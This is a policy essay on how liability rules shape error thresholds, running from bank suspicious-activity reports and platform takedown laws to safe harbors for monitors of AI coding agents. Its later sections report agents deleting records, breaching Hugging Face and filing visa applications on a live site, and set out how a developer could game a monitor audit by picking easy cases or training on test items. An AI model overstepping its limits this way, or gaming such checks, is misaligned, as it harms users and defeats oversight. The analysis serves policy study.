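Suppose a bank is deciding whether to report a case that has probability $p$ of being real money laundering. Let $r$ be the cost of preparing the report, $L$ the average cost of lawsuits over a wrongful report, and $F$ the average penalty for failing to report a real case. Reporting costs $r + (1-p)L$ and not reporting costs $pF$, so reporting is cheaper when

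$$p > \frac{r+L}{F+L}$$

Suppose a report costs a bank $150 to prepare, a wrongful report brings another $1,350 in lawsuits, and missing a real case brings a $15,000 penalty. The bank should then report any case that is at least 9% likely to be real. If the law bars the lawsuits, the threshold falls to 1%, and the bank reports many people it would otherwise have left alone, even though its software and customers are the same. With lawsuits still barred, cutting the penalty for a miss to $1,500 raises the threshold to 10%.

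If the law excuses both errors completely, it no longer influences the threshold, which the firm then sets to suit its other interests, such as its reputation or costs.

### Bank reports: false alarms excused, misses punished

US law on suspicious activity reports is close to the one-sided case. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a financial institution that reports "any possible violation of law or regulation" to a government agency is not liable to anyone for doing so. The immunity covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts, including claims over the institution's failure to tell the customer about the report.

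*AER Advisors, Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, shows how far this protection can go. Because the case ended before trial, the court had to assume that the customers' allegations were true. William and Peter Deutsch, a father and son, held millions of shares in China Medical. They alleged that their broker, Fidelity, secretly lent about 1.8 million of those shares to short sellers and then could not get most of them back. The share price nearly tripled in June 2012 while Fidelity was buying replacements. Fidelity then reported the Deutsches for manipulating the price. They said it did so to hide its own misconduct. Regulators investigated and took no action, but Peter Deutsch and the family's investment adviser each spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the matter.

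The court dismissed the lawsuit, following its own 2003 decision in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular*, which held that the immunity doesn't depend on good faith. Most courts that have considered the question give unqualified protection, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, protects an institution only if it had a "good faith suspicion" of a violation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Deutsches' case in February 2020, according to Jones Day (2020), the law firm that represented Fidelity. That left the disagreement among the courts in place.

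Requiring good faith would deter firms from filing malicious reports. It would also make honest firms defend their reasons in court, even though federal law forbids them to reveal that a report exists. The First Circuit preferred to leave malicious reports to the government, which can punish them with fines and prison. The disagreement matters less for automated monitoring. A bank that relies on badly tuned software may honestly suspect thousands of innocent customers, and both versions of the rule protect it, so neither gives it a reason to reduce its false-positive rate.

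The immunity applies to the report, so it does not clearly extend to freezing or closing an account. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified what staff may say, which gave customers a slightly better chance to correct mistakes. A bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment, or mention that a restriction may relate to suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal a report (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

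Misses have no comparable protection. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a brokerage, $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. According to Morrison Foerster, this was FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker under that law and its second against the same firm. One narrow exception, 31 U.S.C. 5333, protects a bank that keeps a suspect's account open at the written request of a law enforcement agency.

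### When reports stop carrying information

Punishing banks more heavily for missing money laundering can fail to catch more launderers. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) models a bank that monitors transactions without ever being sure which are criminal, and a government that uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, and each report becomes a weaker sign of crime.

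Suppose a bank has 1,000 transactions that each have a 30% chance of being money laundering, 9,000 with a 3% chance and 90,000 with a 0.1% chance. Each report costs $150, the reports all look alike, and the government can investigate 1,000 of them.

| Expected penalty for a miss | Bank's threshold | Transactions reported | Laundering cases reported | Cases found by investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
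| $1,000 | 15% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 | 570 | 57 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.015% | 100,000 | 660 | 7 |

In the last row, the bank reports every transaction, so its own miss rate falls to zero, but investigators find almost nothing. They would do as well choosing transactions at random. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report. In the middle row, a fee of $1,350 would raise the bank's threshold back to 15%.

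Real reports are less uniform than this. A bank describes why it is suspicious, so investigators can start with the most serious cases and search the rest later. Evidence from Italy also suggests that pressure on banks can work. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

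The Italian result is consistent with the model. A bank that has been reporting too little can respond to an inspection by finding real cases, and dilution becomes a problem only when the pressure is excessive. Inspectors can also show a bank what it overlooked, which a fine alone can't. It is hard to judge from outside whether the pressure on US banks is excessive. The American Bankers Association says that 25% to 50% of suspicious activity reports concern structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to avoid a reporting limit, and have "minimal law enforcement value". But the association represents banks that would like to file fewer reports.

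### Intimate images: the same pattern with a deadline

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms similar incentives. When someone depicted in an intimate image published without their consent sends a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule also covers realistic AI fakes. The duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts that make its publication appear unlawful, is not liable even if the publication was lawful.

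Suppose a platform that wrongly rejects a valid request has a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $500. Suppose also that removing a harmless image costs it $5 in lost revenue and goodwill. It should then remove any reported image with at least a 1% chance of being covered by the law. If checking a request properly costs more than $5, the platform does best to remove every reported image without checking. Because the platform also searches for identical copies, one mistaken or malicious request can then remove an image from the whole site.

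There is a good argument for favoring removal. An intimate image can spread to thousands of people in a day and nobody can recall it, while a platform can usually restore an image it removed by mistake. The low threshold also applies only to reported images and their copies, not to every upload. But the Act doesn't require the platform to let the uploader object, or to restore anything. A cautious platform could remove the image immediately and review it afterward, but the law gives it little reason to pay for the review.

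### Missed laundering: the 2026 proposals

US financial regulators have proposed to move the other way by excusing some misses. In April 2026, FinCEN acknowledged in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) that an institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The proposal would separate how a bank designs its program, called establishing the program, from how well the bank carries it out. Once a bank had properly established a program, FinCEN and the regulators acting on its behalf could take major action over how the bank carried it out only if the failure was "significant or systemic".

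The excuse would not protect a badly designed program, including one that the bank had failed to update as its business changed, and it would not affect criminal liability. It would cover only actions based on the duty to have a program, so the separate duty to report suspicious transactions would remain. It would also apply only to banks, although the rest of the proposal covers ten other kinds of institution, including brokers and casinos.

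FinCEN's examples of serious failures include repeatedly ignoring warnings and using monitoring systems that don't capture "material volumes or types of transactions", which describes TD Bank's gap well. If a bank's own tests showed that a type of customer was high-risk and it kept treating that type as low-risk, its program would not even count as properly designed. The proposal would therefore not protect a bank that kept a threshold its own analyses had discredited, as Merrill Lynch did. Merrill is a broker, so the new protection would not cover it anyway.

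A bank with a sound, documented reason for its alert threshold would be much safer from major action by examiners. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgment for the bank's, so an examiner who merely preferred a lower threshold would have little basis for such action. Banks could raise thresholds for low-risk customers and move analysts to riskier ones, which is what FinCEN wants. They could also raise thresholds mainly to save money, so it matters a lot whether examiners look at evidence of what the bank misses.

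The provisions on new technology are more modest than some descriptions suggest. A bank that experimented responsibly with AI would not face a higher risk of major action solely because it had used AI. FinCEN's director would also weigh effective use of AI in the bank's favor when deciding whether to act. Neither provision excuses the AI's errors. If a new model closed thousands of alerts that should have led to reports, the bank could still be responsible for a systemic failure. But a bank would have less reason to keep an inferior old system just because examiners were used to it.

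On July 7, 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule for the banks it supervises. The main difference, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026), is that the Federal Reserve left out FinCEN's proposed requirement that other regulators give it 30 days' notice before major supervisory action and consider its views. The vote was 6–1, according to Davis Polk (2026). Barr dissented, objecting in *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026) to a "new, undefined standard" that might make it harder to establish whether banks were complying.

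### What counts as systemic

Barr's objection is especially relevant to automated monitoring. An analyst who overlooks one suspicious payment has clearly made an isolated error, but software with one wrong setting may overlook the same kind of payment thousands of times. A bank could call this a single technical mistake, while a regulator could call it systemic because of its effects. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that regulators would have discretion to interpret these subjective terms. Counting the affected transactions would make more sense than counting the faults, because counting faults would give the most heavily automated banks the broadest excuse.

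About 95% of the comments supported FinCEN's general approach, according to *What 111 industry voices told FinCEN about the future of AML* (Perelman, 2026), though Perelman works for a company that sells monitoring software and the commenters were mostly from the industry. Many supporters wanted FinCEN to define "significant or systemic" and to put the protection for documented decisions in the binding text instead of the accompanying explanation. Software vendors and some large banks wanted regulators to reward the use of AI, while credit unions wanted an assurance that institutions without it would not be at a disadvantage.

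The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, made the main argument against the standard. It said that sanctioned actors don't need to bring down a bank's whole program: "They need to exploit one gap at one institution." Transparency International US, an anti-corruption group, also thought the standard too loose. An isolated miss can indeed do great harm, but a bank that fears a penalty for every miss may respond with the defensive reporting that Takáts describes, which makes the important cases harder to find. It would be better to judge a failure partly by the harm it allowed, so that one gap used by a hostile state could count as significant.

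The change may also be smaller than it looks. FinCEN's director had already said in 2014 that the bureau would bring civil actions over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", according to McGuireWoods' *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026). The change could affect routine supervision more, since banks have complained that examiners treat minor defects as failures of the whole program. In late October 2026, Morrison Foerster still described both rules as proposals. According to Troutman's *FinCEN's AML Reset* (2026), FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it became final.

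### Copyright: misses excused until someone complains

Since 1998, U.S. law has conditionally excused platforms for copyright infringement they miss. Under 17 U.S.C. 512, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that stores users' files owes no damages for infringing uploads it doesn't know about, and it has no duty to look for them. To keep this protection, it must promptly remove a file after a valid notice from the copyright owner, have a policy for banning repeat infringers and meet several other conditions. If it loses the protection, the owner still has to prove that the platform is liable.

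The same law excuses good-faith removals that turn out to be wrong, if the platform lets the uploader object. The uploader sends a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The platform forwards it to the person who complained, then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless that person sues. A platform that follows these steps has no reason to judge the dispute itself.

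The arrangement encourages platforms to remove almost anything named in a properly completed notice, because they risk damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement if they ignore a valid notice and nothing if they remove a lawful file. The counter-notice corrects some of the resulting errors, but slowly. In October 2008 John McCain's presidential campaign complained that YouTube had taken down its advertisements after copyright notices from broadcasters. With the election weeks away, an advertisement could lose most of its value during a delay of two weeks or more.

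The law also largely excuses false alarms by the people and programs that send notices. A sender is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting that material is infringing. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But a sender who honestly believes the material infringes is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. One automated system can therefore remove a lawful video because another sent a mistaken notice, without either operator owing the uploader anything.

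### Europe: encouragement to search, with a duty to be careful

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act also excuses a platform for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The rule covers all illegal content, not only copyright infringement. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A platform can therefore leave a doubtful post up with less risk than under a rule that treats every valid notice as a reason to remove.

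Basing liability on knowledge can discourage platforms from running a supervisor at all, because the more they search, the more they know. Under Article 7, a platform does not lose its protection solely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. But if the software finds an illegal post and the platform leaves it up, Article 6 no longer protects the platform for that post. The platform therefore still has a reason to remove borderline posts that its staff have examined.

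The Act restrains false positives in ways that US law does not. Under its preamble, diligence includes safeguards for legal content, and automated tools should be reliable enough to "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". Platforms must also give reasons for removals and handle complaints, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. The Act therefore excuses honest misses more readily than careless removals, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate for either.

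### Section 230: both errors excused

The United States gives platforms much broader protection on most content issues other than copyright. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as the publisher of a defamatory message, partly because it screened messages for offensive language. Its competitor CompuServe, which did not screen messages, had escaped liability four years earlier. Under the two decisions, a company risked liability for harmful messages it missed only if it had tried to catch them, so the easiest way to avoid liability was to stop screening.

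Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, which excuses most misses. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the victim had told the company about the false posts. Subsection (c)(2) excuses false positives by protecting good-faith removal of material the platform considers objectionable, even if the material is constitutionally protected. Many courts also apply (c)(1) to removals, in which case the platform doesn't have to show good faith. The main exceptions to Section 230 are federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims.

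Part of Section 230 also protects companies that supply filtering software, and courts have applied it to programs that block other programs. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit protected Kaspersky, a security company, after its software blocked a program that displayed advertisements. Ten years later, the same court considered a claim that Malwarebytes had labeled a competitor's security software a potential threat to harm the competitor. It held that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. The immunity therefore still covers a company that mistakenly flags another company's software, but it may not cover one that raises a false alarm deliberately.

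Because Section 230 excuses both kinds of error, it gives platforms little legal reason to raise or lower their threshold for removing posts. Advertisers, users and politicians put much more pressure on them. Meta could therefore require much stronger evidence before removing posts in 2025 without greatly changing its liability in the United States. Supporters of Section 230 value this freedom because a platform can try a new filter without risking a lawsuit over every mistake. But a platform can also tolerate a very high error rate of either kind if the people harmed are not customers it is afraid to lose.

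### Upload filters: a legal limit on false alarms

EU copyright law is stricter than Section 230 about both errors. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large video and music platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. To avoid liability, they must make "best efforts" to get permission from copyright owners and to block works that owners have identified, and they must act quickly on notices. Poland challenged the rule in the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads in advance, which would threaten free expression.

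In its 2022 judgment in case C-401/19, the Court agreed that many platforms would in practice need automatic filters, but it upheld the rule because of its safeguards. A filter that might not adequately distinguish unlawful content from lawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court also noted that the directive treats the two errors differently. Platforms must make their best efforts to stop infringement, but they must achieve the result of keeping lawful uploads available. Nobody can require them to block material if they would have to assess its legality independently.

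A filter can match songs perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose it finds 10,000 videos that contain a protected song, and 1,000 of them are lawful parodies or quotations. If the platform blocks every match, 10% of the blocked videos are lawful. The Court set no maximum rate, so it's unclear whether 10% is too many. Platforms also still have a financial reason to block, because copyright owners can sue for damages over videos the filter misses, while users whose parodies are blocked will usually only file a complaint.

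Germany's law on Article 17 makes the ruling easier to apply. It presumes that certain short excerpts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a film or song, if the user adds other material and earns little or nothing from the result. The platform generally has to leave such a clip up until it has decided any complaint from the copyright owner, and it owes no damages for infringement in the meantime. Germany thus excuses platforms for missing some minor infringements so that they can avoid blocking lawful clips.

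### The rules compared

In the table, a wrongful report or removal counts as a false positive. The entry for the 2026 proposals describes what they would do if regulators adopted them.

| Rule | False positives | Misses | Main condition | Conduct it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3) | Excused | Punishable | Good faith, in some courts only | Reporting doubtful cases |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Excused | Punishable after a valid request | Removal in good faith | Removing reported images without much checking |
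| FinCEN and Federal Reserve proposals | Unchanged | Partly excused unless significant or systemic | A properly designed program | Moving effort from low-risk to high-risk customers |
| 17 U.S.C. 512 | Excused | Excused until notice or knowledge | Prompt removal, and restoration after a counter-notice | Removing first and letting the uploader object |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 6 and 7 | Not excused | Excused until knowledge | Prompt action, and diligence in voluntary searches | Searching carefully and removing clear violations |
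| Section 230 | Mostly excused | Mostly excused | Good faith under (c)(2) | Setting thresholds for business reasons |
| Article 17 after C-401/19 | Not excused | Excused after best efforts | Filters that adequately separate lawful from unlawful uploads | Blocking clear matches and leaving doubtful ones up |

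## Liability for AI monitors and the terms of a safe harbor

Statutes excuse some errors by banks and platforms. Developers and users of AI monitors mostly have no such protection, so general law decides who pays for a monitor's errors. Suppose a software company runs a coding agent for a dental clinic, and the monitor lets through a command that deletes the clinic's patient records. The clinic can sue the software company, which can then try to recover the money from the developer of the agent and its monitor. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few US precedents establish who is responsible for damage by rogue agents, or how careful companies have to be. Fault is also hard to assign because the developer's training and the user's instructions both shape what an agent does.

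### Negligence and industry custom

To win a negligence claim, the clinic has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A missed violation isn't enough to show this, since even a careful company's monitor misses some. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case: a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

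Suppose the company's agents attempt ten destructive commands a year, each of which would do $100,000 of damage. A monitor with a 17% miss rate lets through $170,000 of expected damage, and one with an 8% miss rate lets through $80,000. If the better monitor costs $40,000 more a year and its extra false alarms waste another $20,000, it prevents $90,000 of expected damage for $60,000, so the company should buy it. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but under the test, false alarms are part of the cost of a stricter monitor.

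The company might reply that all its competitors use the cheaper monitor. Hand had already rejected that kind of defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and tug owners did not generally supply one. Hand still held the owners liable because a reliable set cost little, and wrote of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." US courts still treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof.

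Several major coding agents now come with monitors, so industry custom would count against a company that switched off every check. A company with a typical monitor would be in a better position, but a court could still ask why it never measured the miss rate. The court could also ask why nobody told the agent which files it was allowed to touch, since adding one sentence to that effect prevented most of a monitor's misses in the test by Yang and colleagues.

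Someone harmed by a wrongful block has a weaker claim. The usual harm is lost time or money, and negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. A claim is more realistic if the block leads to physical harm, for example by stopping a home-automation agent from closing a gas valve.

### What the contract leaves

For financial losses, the contract usually matters more than negligence law. Software suppliers typically refuse to promise that their products are error-free, exclude lost profits, and cap other damages at the customer's fees for the previous year. If the software company pays $24,000 a year for its agent and owes the clinic $500,000, it must cover at least $476,000 itself under such a cap.

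The clinic never agreed to the developer's terms, so the cap doesn't bind it, but the clinic would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care. Many courts also refuse to enforce such caps in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that conceals a serious fault therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one whose monitor misses errors.

### The new European rules

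European law gives some victims a much easier claim. The EU updated its 1985 rules on compensation for defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. A monitor can count as a component of the agent, so a separate company that supplied it may also be liable.

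The directive covers only harm to individuals: death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs could claim, but a clinic could not claim for its records. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Most errors by the monitors of coding agents will therefore fall outside the directive.

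Where it does apply, the hardest question will often be whether a miss shows a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody can reasonably expect a monitor to catch everything. To help victims prove a defect, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defense in some cases. The defense would be hard to use for errors on ambiguous requests, because an independent test has already found an 81% miss rate on them.

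Businesses have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The Commission proposed easier rules of proof for AI claims in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing AI liability rules back.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, and the provider must state the level in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override it. These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). They now start on December 2,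 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Most monitors of coding agents are not high-risk. A monitor of agents running a power grid probably would be, because the high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure. If such a monitor broke the accuracy rule and somebody was hurt, the victim's claim would also be easier to prove, since courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

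### Error rates as advertising claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements to consumers, and a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim, such as a published error rate, before making it. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 it acted against Evolv, a maker of security scanners, over claims that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings.

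By this standard, Anthropic's statement that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach looks fairly safe, because it gives the size and source of the sample. An unqualified promise to block 83% of dangerous actions would be much easier to challenge, using the results on ambiguous requests. A slogan such as "safety you can trust" is harder to test than either, so a cautious company has a reason to publish no number.

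The FTC is looking at how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safeguards, and on October 14, 2026, it demanded documents from both companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials. The FTC could use these records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The demands are part of an investigation and do not establish that any statement was false. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

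### Safe harbors so far

Texas already has an AI safe harbor in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The Act bans developing or using AI with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm, to discriminate unlawfully, or for a few other purposes. A company is not liable under the Act if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, testing, or following state guidelines. It is also not liable if it finds the violation by internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following the framework without finding the violation does not appear to be enough.

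This safe harbor does little for the operator of a monitor. An accidental miss seldom violates a law that requires intent, and only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. The clinic could still sue the operator for negligence.

California considered much stronger protection and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill SB 813 as granting civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Private organizations chosen by the attorney general would have issued the certificates. The law firm Pillsbury noted an exception for intentional misconduct. A later version created only a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

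The bill became law on September 9, 2026 without either protection. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. A good audit may help persuade a jury, but its legal effect is now much like that of following industry custom.

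Federal bills differ on how much liability AI developers should bear. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, possibly including those of Texas and California. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish its specifications and known limits.

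The White House has moved toward protecting companies that report their own incidents. In October 2026 its AI task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. By mid-November it was urging agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that reported incidents voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A memo dated December 7 gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, but companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. Geller (2026) says in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the government worries it doesn't know enough about mounting threats.

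An agency can promise not to impose its own penalties, but it generally cannot take away a victim's right to sue unless Congress passes a law.

| Rule or proposal | Protection | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Act | No liability to the state | The company discovers the violation in an approved way | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Immunity from injury and property claims | Certification by a private body | Dropped |
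| SB 813, final version | None, but a court can consider an audit | Voluntary audit under state-recognized standards | Law since September 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity when professionals use the AI | Published specifications and limits | Introduced in 2025 |
| White House memo | Lighter liability, in a form that agencies must propose | Voluntary report, with the company still responsible for repairs | Issued in December 2026 |

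### What to require in return

A safe harbor can depend on the processes a company follows or on how well its monitor performs. SB 813 moved toward the first approach. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, while the final law covers internal controls and processes. Auditors can check a process more easily than performance, and a small company can follow one without running large tests. But a company can complete every form while its monitor misses half of all violations. A measured miss rate is better evidence of the risk, provided the test resembles real use.

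The safe harbor must also specify which errors it excuses. Excusing wrongful blocks would change little, because they rarely lead to damages now. Excusing misses would be worth much more to developers, but it would encourage them to raise the threshold for blocking, which causes more misses. A maximum miss rate would limit this, but a developer could meet it by blocking far too much. Developers should therefore have to publish both error rates, and the safe harbor may also need a maximum rate of wrongful blocks.

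There is a good case for excluding harm that nobody can undo, such as an injury or a leaked medical record, from the safe harbor, because the operator could often have denied the agent access. However, the exclusion would leave developers liable for many of the largest claims, which are the ones they most want protection from. If the safe harbor covers only small, repairable losses, few developers will accept audits in return.

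Incident reports would help regulators find errors that tests miss. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not consider the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents serious enough for the state's mandatory reporting rule. EU rules did not require an independent investigation. Some companies already report more than they have to. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic told the government that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A safe harbor could reward such reporting by covering only incidents a company reports promptly.

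American aviation regulators have long offered pilots a similar bargain. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. AI companies, like pilots, can report only what they notice, so a safe harbor would also need random audits of actions the monitor let through.

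Finally, protection should expire, perhaps after a year, or sooner if the developer replaces the model behind the monitor or the agent.

### How a developer could pass the test

Suppose a law excuses a developer for its monitor's misses if the monitor's audited miss rate is no more than 10%, much as a payment firm keeps its exemption while fraud stays under a ceiling. The monitor misses 4% of plain violations, such as deleting a folder the user said to keep, and 54% of violations that depend on what an ambiguous request meant. In real use, 30% of violations are ambiguous, but the developer is allowed to choose the 500 violations in the test.

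| Test set | Plain violations | Ambiguous violations | Missed | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as real use | 350 | 150 | 95 | 19% |
| Developer's mix | 450 | 50 | 45 | 9% |

The developer passes the test without improving the monitor. Every test case may be realistic, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. If agents attempt 1,000 violations in a year, the monitor misses about 190, and the developer is not liable for any of those misses.

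The developer could pass by choosing easy cases, training the monitor on the test cases, or using a stricter threshold during the test than customers do. It could also retake the test until the monitor passes. If the test allows ten misses in 100 violations, a monitor that misses 12% of violations in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of passing on a single try and an 87% chance of passing at least once in five.

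The auditor should therefore choose the cases, keep them secret, and match their mix to the real-traffic violations that appear in audits and incident reports. It should test the version and threshold that customers use, and count every attempt. The law could also allow for chance by requiring the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate to be below 10%. The monitor could then miss at most 36 of the 500 violations, instead of 50.

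These rules depend on an auditor with no reason to be lenient. SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who hopes for repeat business may choose an easy mix of test cases. In an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories also polluted less. A regulator could assign auditors to AI monitors in the same way.

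### Whether to have a safe harbor

A full safe harbor leaves victims with the loss. If a monitor misses 90 violations a year and each does $5,000 of damage, the harbor shifts $450,000 in annual losses from the developer to people who probably had no say in which monitor was used. A fund could compensate them instead. The United States largely shields vaccine makers from injury lawsuits but pays victims from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A small charge on each agent session could finance a similar fund, although investigators would need logs good enough to show what the agent did.

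Safe harbors can also keep standards from improving. Once a developer's monitor meets the error ceiling, the law gives the developer little reason to improve it, even if a better method becomes cheap. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can consider such a method as soon as it is available, while a legislature may take years to lower the ceiling. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported voluntary certification but warned lawmakers against locking in expectations too early.

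The best argument for a safe harbor is that without one, companies have a reason not to measure their errors. If a developer finds that its monitor misses half of all violations on ambiguous requests, anyone who sues it can use that finding as evidence. The SEC used Merrill Lynch's own analyses against it in this way. US evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but this protection does not cover tests done before the accident.

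This argument has limits, because Anthropic published its monitor's miss rates without a safe harbor, and a court can also hold a failure to test against a company. The fear of creating evidence probably matters more for companies that gain less from a reputation for openness.

A narrower safe harbor could protect a company's measurements of its monitor's errors and leave the victim's claim intact. Regulators would waive penalties for errors that a company finds and promptly reports, and courts would not accept its audit results as proof of negligence. The victim could still use the incident logs and show that a better monitor was available at a reasonable price. This harbor would make some cases harder to prove, but it would give companies a reason to test without excusing the damage. It would also suit current US policy better than broad immunity. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary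 Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, and this approach depends on victims being able to sue.
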